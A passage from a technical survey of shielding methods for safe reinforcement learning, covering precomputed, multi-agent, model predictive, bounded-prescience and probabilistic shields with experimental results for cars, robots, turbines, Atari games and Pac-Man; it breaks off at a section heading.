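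The third problem needed only a crude abstraction. A car had to drive clockwise around a block in a 480×480-pixel area without hitting a wall. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield received only information about which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. That is enough because a car driving straight at a wall can turn parallel to it within about 23 pixels. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

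In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine that collects divers. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. With the shield, the submarine never broke either rule and scored about the same as without it. The agent worked from screen images, but the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need sensors for all three. In the published version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues replaced *Seaquest* with a maze like that of *Pac-Man*. The shield for the maze took less than 7 seconds to compute, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode.

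Computing the shield for the water tank took less than a second. Two learning algorithms both found the best policy with or without the shield, but they found it much sooner with the shield.

These experiments had no violations, as the proof implies for any simulator that fits its abstraction, so they provide little evidence about how often a designer's abstraction is wrong. The results on reward are more informative, since no theorem implied faster learning. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this is unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state.

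The tool by Pranger and Könighofer now includes a Python library, TempestPy, that applies shields inside Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning environments. It can also handle games with several players and random events.

### Why the cost grows

The number of game states is the product of the sizes of the two automata, so refining either one multiplies the total. If the tank's valve had to keep each setting for $N$ seconds, the requirement automaton would need $2N$ ordinary states. Bands of a tenth of a liter would give the abstraction 1,000 states.

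Adding components multiplies the number of states, as adding variables to a grid does, so two tanks have $600^2 = 360{,}000$ combined states. If the tanks are independent, the designer can give each one its own shield and solve two games of about 600 states each. If the first tank drains into the second, the safety of one depends on the other, and separate games no longer describe the problem correctly.

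However, the game can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. The *Seaquest* shield has no states for the images the agent processes, and the tank's shield has none for energy use. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as an advantage over computing a complete controller, which requires a faithful model of the whole system.

### One shield for each region

The growth is most severe when several agents share an environment, because their actions multiply as well as their states. Two agents with five moves each have 25 joint actions, and four agents have 625. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) first extended the 2018 construction directly, using a central shield that checks the joint action of all agents and, if it is unsafe, changes the moves of as few agents as possible. On their grid maps, they could not compute such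 a shield for more than two agents.

The alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into regions and gives each region its own shield. Agents join and leave shields as they cross borders. Suppose a corridor has six cells, with one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. An agent in cell 4 wants to move to cell 3, where another agent is standing still. The shield for cells 4 to 6 must allow the agent to leave, and the shield for cells 1 to 3 must allow it to join. The second shield blocks the move, so the agent stays in cell 4. The shield for cells 4 to 6 must be built to handle this case, so it cannot let a third agent into cell 4 until the first has left.

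ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared central and factored shields on four maps with two agents each. Without a shield, agents trained with CQ-learning, an algorithm that considers other agents only where conflicts arise, still collided an average of 0.2 to 0.9 times after training. With either type of shield, they never collided. The central shield also shortened routes on three of the four maps, including one where the average fell from 43 steps to 28. Factored shields sometimes led to worse policies than the central shield. On that same map, the average reward was 38 with factored shields, 74 with the central shield and 30 with no shield. One likely reason is that agents lose time at the borders.

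Four agents crossing an open area were too many for a central shield. Without shields, they collided about 14,400 times during 20,000 training episodes in one layout and about 200 times in another. Factored shields reduced both numbers to zero. In the layout with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones because the collision penalty was small compared with the gain from a direct route. Every shield in these experiments took less than two minutes to compute.

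In their work on multi-agent systems, Brorholt and colleagues object that factoring brings no significant gain unless the regions are small enough that few agents ever meet in one. The agents also have to exchange requests with the shields at every border.

### One shield for each agent

Brorholt and colleagues instead give each agent its own permanent shield, as they did for the line of cars. Their general rule puts the agents in an order and lets each assume only the guarantees of earlier agents, so no two guarantees can each depend on the other.

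A simulated chemical plant illustrates the rule in a more complex system. Ten production units with storage tanks pass material to one another, and the last two supply consumers. No tank may reach 50 liters, and the last two may not run empty. Unit 9 cannot keep its tank from running empty on its own, because its outside supplier delivers less than the consumer may demand. It can if the units that feed it never run empty, so the designers added the guarantee that no unit runs empty. The ten shields then took less than a second to compute, whereas computing a single shield for the whole plant was infeasible.

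The same order helped with learning. The researchers trained the agents one at a time, each after the agents its results depended on. In the plant, this reduced the cost to 172, compared with 292 when a single shielded policy controlled everything and 291 for the best result of MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm, without a shield. In a line of ten cars, where cost measures the gaps between them, the shielded agents reached 26,435. The best MAPPO policy had a lower cost, 16,854, because it kept the cars very close together and allowed some crashes, which the shield is designed to prevent. Most MAPPO runs had far higher costs than the shielded agents because of penalties for crashing.

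Someone has to come up with the guarantees, and Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art". Separate shields can also rule out good joint behavior. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The best outcome is that the first chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. A shield that must keep the first agent safe whatever the second does has to forbid 1, and so does the second agent's shield, so both agents can only choose 0.

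The first agent's shield can allow 1 if the second agent promises to always choose 0 and its shield enforces that promise. Adalat and colleagues call a set of promises, one per agent, a contract. Their program searches many short candidate formulas and keeps each contract whose promises together imply the overall requirement and which the separate shields can enforce from the start. It checks all of a contract's promises at once, so two agents may rely on each other, which the ordered rule forbids. During training, a selection algorithm tries the surviving contracts and favors those that bring more reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so safety never depends on which contract it selects.

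The experiments with contracts used six simulated environments. In three of them, no ordinary factored shield could meet the requirement. In one of these, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The third agent can never safely enter if it must expect the others to walk away at any moment. Where ordinary factored shields existed, contracts brought higher rewards, close to those of a shielded central controller for all agents. The method can find only contracts that its formulas can express, and the experiments limited the formulas to a nesting depth of two.

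Splitting the model also helps when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into smaller models that pass information to one another, so that their shields can be computed in parallel.

### Better variables

For continuous motion, even finding the moves of the game takes a lot of computation, because the designer has to know every cell that can be reached from some point in a given cell. For the bouncing ball, an analysis guaranteed to find all the moves took 41 hours. The ball's original shield took 19 minutes, using a method that samples points instead and gives up part of the guarantee.

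In their work on transformed state spaces, Brorholt and colleagues also tested a satellite that circles a center and can move inward or outward to avoid round obstacles. Computing the shield on a grid of horizontal and vertical position took 176,400 cells and 2 minutes 41 seconds. On a grid of angle and distance from the center, it took 27,300 cells and 10 seconds. The second grid was also more accurate, because the first had unnecessarily marked a wide area around the central obstacle as unsafe.

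That accuracy affected the agent's reward. A satellite trained to visit randomly placed targets scored 1.50 on average with the second shield, from the transformed grid, and 0.79 with the first. A satellite with no shield, which was free to fly through obstacles, scored 1.12. The second shield also gave the best result in the other two systems. The designer can reduce storage further by converting the finished table into a decision tree, which has 544 nodes for the satellite and only 49 for the ball, few enough for a small onboard computer.

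### Limits on acceleration and jerk

Some requirements limit how a vehicle moves as well as where it is. Hard braking can hurt a passenger, and so can jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) expresses these limits in terms of recent positions. With one time unit per step, the speed is $s_t - s_{t-1}$ and the acceleration is $s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}$. Jerk requires four positions, and a limit of order $k$ requires $k + 1$.

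The simplest way to build a shield is to treat every sequence of $k+1$ positions as one state of the game. Cano and colleagues show that a shield needs to remember only $k$ positions, because the candidate successor supplies the last one, and that some requirements cannot be enforced with fewer. The worst-case computation time is still proportional to $|S|^{k+1} \cdot |A|$. On a grid of 21×21 positions with a limit on jerk, $|S|^{k+1}$ is about 38 billion. A vehicle can reach only a few cells in one step, so most of these sequences never occur, and skipping them reduces the computation considerably.

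The paper's fastest method adds the limits one at a time. It first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the walls, then considers speeds only for those positions, and then accelerations only for the remaining speeds. It excludes any sequence that already breaks the speed limit from the jerk calculation. It produces exactly the same shield as the other methods.

The table gives some of their measurements for a simulated car on a two-dimensional grid. They stopped each computation after 60 seconds. The last column shows the share of sequences that the earlier limits had removed before the final round.

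| Grid | Number of limits | Simplest method | Remembering $k$ positions | One limit at a time | Removed early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40×40 | 3 | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s | 0% |
| 20×20 | 5 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s | 90% |
| 20×20, other limits | 5 | 46.5 s | 5.4 s | 6.5 s | 59% |
| 540×120 | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s | 90% |
| 540×120, faster car | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s | 0% |

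Memory use also fell, from 4.7 gigabytes to 0.13 in the second row. The limit of one minute on a laptop is strict, and a designer who needs to compute the shield only once could wait much longer. Even so, computation time can rise suddenly, as the last two rows show. Both use the same grid, but in the last row the car can move up to 16 cells per step instead of 12, and the limits on its motion are slightly looser. With these changes, the early rounds removed nothing, and the computation, which had taken 24 seconds, did not finish within the minute.

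## Checking an action by simulation at run time

A shield computed in advance has to cover every state the agent might reach, and for a line of three cars that computation had not finished after 12 hours. A shield can instead run each time the agent proposes an action and simulate only what would follow from that action in the current state. The designer still has to supply a labelled safe set and a model of the environment, but does not have to compute the winning region.

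Two main designs check actions by simulation. Model predictive shielding simulates a retreat to safety after an action and allows the action if the retreat would succeed. A bounded-prescience shield allows an action if it finds any continuation that avoids harm for a fixed number of steps. If the simulation is too short, model predictive shielding becomes overcautious, while a bounded-prescience shield becomes unsafe.

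### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, uses the example of an autonomous car. Engineers have good models of how cars move, and the car's sensors can locate obstacles, but every street has a different layout. A shield computed in advance would need to include the obstacles' positions in its state variables, which multiplies the number of states. A run-time shield only has to handle the obstacles in front of the car.

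Model predictive shielding (MPS) needs a backup policy $\pi_b$ and an invariant set $I$. The set $I$ contains states in which the backup policy can keep the agent forever without leaving the labelled safe set. For a walking robot, $I$ could be the states in which it stands upright at rest, and the backup policy would slow the robot down and then keep it standing. When the learned policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the shield does the following:

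1. It computes the successor $s' = \tau(s,a)$.
2. It simulates the backup policy from $s'$ and tests up to $N$ states, beginning with $s'$ itself. If it finds a state in $I$, it allows $a$. If it first finds a state outside the labelled safe set, it rejects $a$.
3. If it has tested $N$ states and none was in $I$, it also rejects $a$.
4. After a rejection, the agent executes $\pi_b(s)$ instead.

After each real step, the shield repeats the check from the new state, so the agent never carries out most of the simulated retreats. A running robot may take another stride as long as it could still stop afterwards. If the shield makes it brake, the robot can speed up again as soon as the check succeeds, without stopping first.

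If the agent starts in $I$, it visits only states labelled safe, which can be proved by induction. Call a state recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, passes only through states labelled safe and reaches $I$ within the $N$ states that the shield tests. Let $R_N$ be the set of recoverable states. An agent that starts in $I$ starts in $R_N$. Suppose its current state is in $R_N$. If the shield allows the learned action, it has checked that the next state is in $R_N$. If the shield rejects the action, the agent follows the backup policy for one step. The next state is then either one step further along a safe path to $I$ or already in $I$, where the backup policy keeps the agent. In both cases the next state is in $R_N$, and every state in $R_N$ is labelled safe.

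This is the induction used for the winning region, applied to a smaller set in which the backup policy always supplies the safe action. The shield tests one state at a time for membership in $R_N$, without ever listing the whole set. Each test takes at most $N$ simulated steps, however many states the environment has. If a test runs out of time, the shield can reject the action and the proof still holds.

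### Building the backup policy

Bastani splits the backup policy into two parts. An equilibrium policy keeps the robot at a safe resting point, for example by making a quadcopter hover in place or a swimming robot tread water. A recovery policy drives the robot to such a point from elsewhere. Without a recovery policy, the only recoverable states would be the resting points, and the robot would never move.

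The recovery policy doesn't have to be proved safe in advance, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. It can even be a neural network. Bastani trains one with reinforcement learning, starting it from states that the learned policy visits and rewarding it for reaching $I$. A bad recovery policy fails more often in simulation, so the shield intervenes more often, but the agent stays safe.

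The invariant set $I$ does need a proof. A pole balanced on a cart is at rest when it stands upright, but the slightest push topples it, so $I$ has to be a region around the resting point. Bastani controls the pole there with a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller whose output is a linear function of the state. The regulator comes with a function $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where $x$ is the distance from the resting point in each variable and $P$ is a matrix. An optimization program searches for the largest $c$ such that every state in the region $V(x) \le c$ is labelled safe and $V$ never increases there. A pole that starts inside this region cannot leave it, since leaving would require $V$ to rise above $c$.

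The program works only if the equations of motion are polynomial, and those of a cart and pole are not. Bastani therefore uses a degree-5 polynomial approximation and acknowledges that the formal guarantee no longer holds, although the approximation is very accurate near the resting point.

In the simulated test, a cart had to move right at a target speed while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of vertical. Bastani trained both the learned policy and the recovery policy on 200-step episodes, set $N = 100$, and measured the results over 100 random runs. In 200-step tests, the learned policy was perfectly safe without a shield, so adding the shield only reduced the distance the cart covered. The cart covered the least distance with a version of the shield that had no recovery policy, because it could not leave the invariant set.

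Bastani then lengthened the episodes to 1,000 steps without retraining. The unshielded policy still travelled far but was almost never safe, while both shielded versions stayed safe 100% of the time. Good behavior in training was therefore poor evidence of safety on a slightly different task, and the shield compensated by checking each action at run time. However, the shield could predict the simulator's motion almost perfectly, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well shielding works when the model has errors.

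### Earlier backup policies

Control engineers used trusted backup controllers long before MPS. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes software that lets engineers upgrade a controller while the plant keeps running. A decision module switches from the new controller to a reliable baseline controller when the new controller's next action would lead to a state from which the baseline could no longer guarantee safety. MPS uses the same design, with a learned policy in place of the new controller.

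Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, brought the backup policy into reinforcement learning. They wanted to tune gas turbines, which hum at high output and can be damaged if the humming gets too strong. They call a move fatal if its reward is below a chosen threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal move from there. A state is critical if some policy can guarantee avoiding fatal moves from there, but at least one available action is fatal or supercritical. The supercritical states are the ones that the iteration for the winning region deletes.

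Their simulated turbine has two variables, fuel $f$ and humming $h$. At each step the agent can raise or lower the fuel by 0.05 or leave it alone, and then

$$
h' = \max\Big(2f'h,\ \frac{f'}{5}\Big), \qquad r = 4f'^2 - \Big(\frac{h' - f'/5}{5}\Big)^2 .
$$

A reward below $-1$ is fatal. At $f = 0.9$ and $h = 1$, the turbine seems to be running well, with a reward of about 3.2. But humming grows whenever fuel is above 0.5, and the agent can lower fuel only gradually. Even if it does so at every step, humming reaches 8.9 on the sixth step and the reward drops to about $-1.7$. The initial state was therefore already supercritical, but a five-step simulation would have ended before the failure.

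Hans and colleagues had no model to simulate with, so their agent used its past data to estimate the lowest reward that would follow if it took an action and then switched to the backup policy. MPS checks much the same thing by simulation. An estimate from past data can be wrong about states the agent has never visited, so Hans and colleagues' agent started from a safe state and gradually widened the area it explored.

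In two experiments, the agent explored most of the area it could safely reach without making a fatal move. It explored less when it used a backup policy learned from 324 recorded steps by a teacher, because that policy was worse at avoiding low rewards and made harmless actions look dangerous. The data were still good enough for a standard learning algorithm to find the best policy in both cases.

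### Random disturbances

A single simulated retreat doesn't show that the real vehicle can retreat safely if wind can push it off the simulated path. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, study a system with known dynamics plus a random disturbance whose distribution is also known. Their backup controller plans a path to a resting point as if there were no disturbance, then makes corrections at each step to stay close to that path.

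The shield checks whether a state is recoverable by simulating the retreat $M$ times with random disturbances. For each time step, it fits a box around the simulated deviations from the planned path. The boxes form a tube around the path. The shield accepts the state if the whole tube lies in the labelled safe set and its end lies in the invariant set.

Li and Bastani use a result from statistical learning theory to decide how many samples are enough. For a system with $n$ variables, if

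$$
M \ge \frac{n \ln(2eM/n) + \ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},
$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the box for a given time step will contain a new random outcome with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ covers bad luck with the real disturbance, and $\delta$ covers bad luck with the samples. For a retreat of $T$ steps, the chance of leaving the tube somewhere is at most $(T+1)\varepsilon$.

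With four variables and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the formula requires the shield to simulate about 605,000 retreats for every check. Li and Bastani therefore computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the invariant set from samples. They acknowledge that these two shortcuts break the theoretical guarantee. They report using 1,500 samples to tighten the backup controller's constraints. With that many samples and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives only $\varepsilon \approx 0.16$ per box, so for a retreat with seven or more boxes the combined bound exceeds 1 and provides no guarantee.

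Even without shortcuts, the theorem guarantees only that a recoverable state very probably leads to another recoverable state at the next step. If the distribution allows exceptionally large disturbances, one will eventually occur in an unlimited run, and no shield can rule that out.

The tests went better than the theory suggests. Li and Bastani used a cart with a pole and two kinds of moving particle that had to reach a goal among random obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each task. The learned policy alone was often unsafe, and ordinary MPS, which simulates the retreat without disturbances, was only slightly safer. The robust version had no violations in any of the three tasks. In the hardest task, where the particle has to steer like a car, the robust version reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%. A simpler backup controller, which treated the motion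 as linear, was just as safe but took over more often because it could recover from fewer states.

### Running an Atari game ahead

The rules of an Atari 2600 game are written in its machine code, so nobody has a convenient model from which to compute a winning region or a retreat. But an emulator can run the game forward from any point, so Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used the emulator as the model in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*.

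Giacobbe and colleagues first wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and tested how well existing agents satisfied them. A program labels each state by reading the number of lives, the score or the colors of certain pixels. Some properties are general, such as never losing a life, and others belong to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. They call a property shallow if, at some point in the 10 frames before any violation, a safe strategy still existed. The rule against overheating is shallow, because the player can stop firing just before the gun gets too hot. The rule against missing every pin in *Bowling* is not, because the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before the miss.

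The agents were trained with five well-known learning algorithms and played each game from 30 starting points. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe. Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by every agent, including the one about overheating, and only 4 were satisfied by every agent. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but no algorithm satisfied even half the properties. The choice of properties was subjective, as Giacobbe and colleagues admit, and some of them, such as bowling a strike every time, require nearly perfect play.

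Their remedy, the bounded-prescience shield, has a horizon $H$. Before each move, it runs the emulator ahead and looks for a path of $H$ steps that starts with the agent's preferred action and visits only safe states. If it finds one, it allows the action; otherwise, it tries the agent's next choice. Giacobbe and colleagues compare this to a rudimentary chess program, which considers every combination of moves up to some limit. The shield has no backup policy, and if every action leads to a violation within $H$ steps, it allows the agent's first choice.

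Giacobbe and colleagues tested the shield with $H = 5$ on two trained agents, one using DQN and the other IQN. It eliminated violations of all the shallow properties, for which 3 steps were already enough, and of some harder ones that the agents had satisfied in most runs but not all. It did not help with properties that need real planning. The DQN agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and the IQN agent violated 21. The shielded agents scored only marginally higher on average, which Giacobbe and colleagues suggest is one reason why training for reward does not teach agents to avoid these violations.

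A longer horizon $H$ would help with some of the remaining properties, but the number of possible paths grows exponentially with it, up to $n^H$ for $n$ actions. An Atari controller allows 18 actions, so five steps can mean 1.9 million paths, and searching the hundreds of frames that *Bowling* requires is infeasible. In practice the search is usually much quicker than the worst case, because the shield first tries the path the agent would take by itself and looks for others only if that one is unsafe.

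### What a short horizon does

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the danger of a short search using a robot that can see two squares ahead. The robot avoids a vat of acid next to it but steps onto a conveyor belt that ends in another vat beyond its view.

The same thing can happen to the braking car described earlier, where the cliff lies beyond $x = 10$. If the car accelerates at $x = 3$, $v = 3$, it can stay on the road for two moves but goes over the cliff on the third. A bounded-prescience shield with $H = 2$ therefore allows the action, while one with $H = 3$ blocks it. But a shield with $H = 3$ still allows the car to accelerate at $x = 1$, $v = 3$, after which it can stay on the road for three moves but goes over on the fourth. A horizon of 4 catches every such case on this road.

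*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) explicitly assumes that there is a number $H^*$ such that once a violation is unavoidable, it occurs within $H^*$ steps. For the car, $H^* = 3$, and the shield must simulate four steps because the first is the action being tested. A designer who doesn't know $H^*$ cannot tell whether a horizon is long enough.

Now suppose MPS shields the car, with full braking as the backup policy and standing still as the invariant set. At $x = 1$, $v = 2$, the proposed action keeps the car's speed unchanged, which is harmless with so much road ahead. With $N = 2$, the shield tests only the next state, $x = 3$, $v = 2$, and the state after one step of braking, $x = 4$, $v = 1$. The car is still moving, so the shield blocks the action, although one more simulated step would have brought the car to a stop at $x = 4$. A car that starts at rest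 under this shield can never go faster than 1.

The table shows how many of the 55 states on the road each shield accepts as the result of an action. The winning region has 45 states.

| Steps simulated, including the action | Bounded-prescience shield | MPS with full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 11 |
| 2 | 49 | 22 |
| 3 | 46 | 32 |
| 4 | 45 | 40 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 |

The bounded-prescience shield begins with every labelled state and removes the bad ones as the horizon grows, whereas MPS begins with the states at rest and adds good ones. With too little computing time, the MPS car therefore loses some speed, but the car with the bounded-prescience shield can go over the cliff. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) likewise states that, for a later shield of the MPS type, the choice of $N$ has no effect on the safety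 proof, but a small $N$ can make the shield more conservative. Beyond a certain length, a larger $N$ makes no significant difference.

MPS covers all 45 states here only because braking is the best backup policy for this car. If a vehicle could also avoid an obstacle by swerving, a backup policy that only brakes would miss some winning states at any horizon. The bounded-prescience shield avoids this limitation by considering every sequence of actions. For five steps in the car example, it must check up to $3^5 = 243$ paths, while MPS simulates one.

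### Use during learning

Neither Bastani nor Giacobbe and colleagues tested their shields on an agent that was still exploring. Bastani trained the policy in a simulator and shielded it afterwards. Li and Bastani did the same and left safe exploration to future work. Giacobbe and colleagues downloaded trained agents and describe shielding as a way to repair agents already in use. Training first and shielding later is natural when an accurate simulator is available, because crashes there do no harm.

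The safety proof for MPS, like the one for the winning region, also covers an agent that is still exploring, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything useful. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reports that when MPS ran throughout training, the backup policy often hindered the agent. In one task, the agent had to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls to reach a goal in the center. Whenever it approached the first opening, the shield pushed it back out, and most of the agents still could not get past the first wall at the end of training. In many tasks, the shield intervened more often as training went on, because the agent learned to head straight for the goal.

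Their alternative, dynamic MPS, keeps the test for recoverable states but changes what happens when an action fails it. A planner searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states, using the agent's value estimates to estimate the reward beyond those five steps. The agent executes the first action of the plan, and falls back on the backup policy only if the planner finds no such sequence. The short horizon does not reduce safety, because the agent can still return to safety from every state in the plan.

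In eight tasks with moving obstacles, the planner reduced interventions by about 76% on average. With thicker walls and an agent that controls its acceleration directly, ordinary MPS intervened 240 times per episode and ended with a return of $-0.9$, while the dynamic version intervened 24 times and ended with a return of 13.0. In most of the five tasks without moving obstacles, the two performed about equally well. The method requires a perfect deterministic model. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimized code, which is too slow for a fast vehicle.

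Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the reward lost to the planner's interventions shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps planned. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five steps, $\gamma^n$ is still 0.95, so the agent's value estimates explain the planner's good results better than this bound does.

A planner cannot help much if the recoverable set is tiny. Goodall tested a shield with a learned model on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns 1 point per step for staying upright and more for moving forward. The backup policy could stabilize the robot only near one posture, and the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps. The robot never fell and scored 1,000 points, all for staying upright. Ordinary and dynamic MPS got the same score. Goodall concludes that complex robots may need richer or learned backup policies.

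*RECREG* (2026) trains the backup policy alongside the task policy. As the backup policy improves, the agent is allowed to act freely in more states.

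## When the next state is random

A shield based on the winning region allows an action only if every possible next state is acceptable. When transitions are random, this rule may leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose a robot walks along an icy path with three lanes, where lane 1 is next to a pool of lava. At each step the robot moves forward and chooses to go straight, shift one lane toward the lava or shift one lane away from it. In lane 3, shifting away is the same as going straight. With probability 0.1, the robot slips and ends up one lane nearer the lava, whatever it chose.

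The iteration for the winning region first deletes lane 1, where every action might end in the lava. It then deletes lane 2, because a slip leads to lane 1, and finally lane 3. The winning region is therefore empty, although a robot that always moves away from the lava needs three slips in a row to fall in from lane 3, and the probability of that is one in a thousand.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the yes-or-no test with a comparison of probabilities. The shield computes how likely each action is to lead to danger and blocks those that are much riskier than the safest one available.

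### The least achievable risk

Let $T$ be the set of unsafe states and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Let $\beta_k(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching $T$ within $k$ steps that any policy can achieve from $s$. This number is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For all other states, $\beta_0(s) = 0$ and

$$
\beta_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \beta_k(s').
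$$

The risk of a single action over $k$ steps is then

$$
\text{val}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \beta_{k-1}(s').
$$

This is the probability of a violation if the agent takes $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The states with $\beta_k(s) = 0$ are exactly those in the set $W_k$ of the earlier iteration, so the new calculation gives the same set and also ranks the states that the old one deleted.

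For the robot on the ice, the risks over four steps are:

| Lane | Away | Straight | Toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.198 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

In lane 2, for example, moving away leads to lane 1 with probability 0.1 and to lane 3 with probability 0.9. The least risk over the remaining three steps is 0.109 from lane 1 and 0.001 from lane 3, so the risk of moving away is $0.1 \times 0.109 + 0.9 \times 0.001 \approx 0.012$.

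The horizon has to be finite here. On an endless path, three slips in a row will eventually happen, so every action in every lane has a risk of 1 and the shield can't use risk to choose between them. Jansen and colleagues met the same problem in their own examples, and they add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. They chose a horizon of 10 steps, so their risk values don't include anything that happens later.

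### How much extra risk to allow

The revised paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), keeps the original rule. The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$
\delta \cdot \text{val}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \text{val}(s,a'),
$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$ the agent may take only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it may take any action. With $\delta = 0.5$ it may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest. The introduction to the paper describes $\delta$ as a limit on the increase in probability, which suggests a subtraction, but the formula compares a ratio.

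Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version, which limits the difference $\text{val}(s,a) - \min_{a'} \text{val}(s,a')$ instead. A third option is an absolute threshold on $\text{val}(s,a)$ itself. The three rules treat the icy path differently:

| Lane | Ratio, $\delta = 0.5$ | Difference of at most 0.05 | Risk of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | away, straight | away | none |
| 2 | away, straight | away, straight | away, straight |
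| 3 | away, straight | all | all |

The ratio rule forbids a 1% risk in lane 3, where the lowest available risk is 0.2%, but accepts a 20% risk in lane 1, where the lowest is 11%. The additive rule is stricter where the stakes are higher, which seems closer to what most designers would want. The ratio rule is also awkward when some action has zero risk, because it then blocks every action with any risk, for any $\delta$ above 0, and so behaves like a classical shield.

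The absolute rule blocks every action in lane 1. Jansen and colleagues considered combining an absolute threshold with a more cautious risk value that assumes the worst possible choices after the current action. This shield's guarantee would hold whatever the agent does later, but the shield can leave the agent with no allowed action, so they preferred the relative rule.

The ratio and difference rules always allow the safest action, so shielding does not change the lowest achievable risk of any state. A program can therefore compute the shield for one state at a time, without storing the whole model in memory. Storing the risks in a table also lets the designer change $\delta$ while the agent is running.

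### Pac-Man and forklifts

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which players collect dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. To estimate the probabilities of the ghosts' moves, they watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each turn, given Pac-Man's approximate distance and direction (near or far, north or south). The model works in any maze because it uses relative positions.

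The full game has about $10^{50}$ states for one classic maze. Most differ only in which dots remain, which does not affect safety, and leaving out the dots reduces the number to about $10^{12}$. That is still too many to analyze together, so the researchers computed the risks separately for each decision, ignored ghosts too far away to arrive within 10 steps, and treated the remaining ghosts one at a time, combining the results as if the collisions were independent events. Assuming independence can underestimate the danger, since the best escape from one ghost may lead toward another.

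The agent earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. It used a simple form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, with only three inputs: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without | Wins with |
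|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, 1 ghost | 10 min | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, 2 ghosts | 18 min | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10, 3 ghosts | 61 min | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, 4 ghosts | 5.5 h | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped a lot, but the ghosts still stopped the shielded agent in one in six episodes in the easiest maze and in every episode in the hardest. With three or four ghosts, a 10-step horizon is too short to keep Pac-Man from getting surrounded. The unshielded agent is a weak baseline because it won only 4% of its games against a single ghost. The researchers also varied the shield's strictness, lowering $\delta$ to allow more actions when the agent stopped making progress and restoring it once progress resumed.

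In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse and carry them to an exit that other forklifts also used. The researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit. The agent delivered all its packages in 16% of episodes with no shield, 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference, so a designer who knows where the danger is can avoid most of the computation.

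### Computing the risk while the agent is on its way

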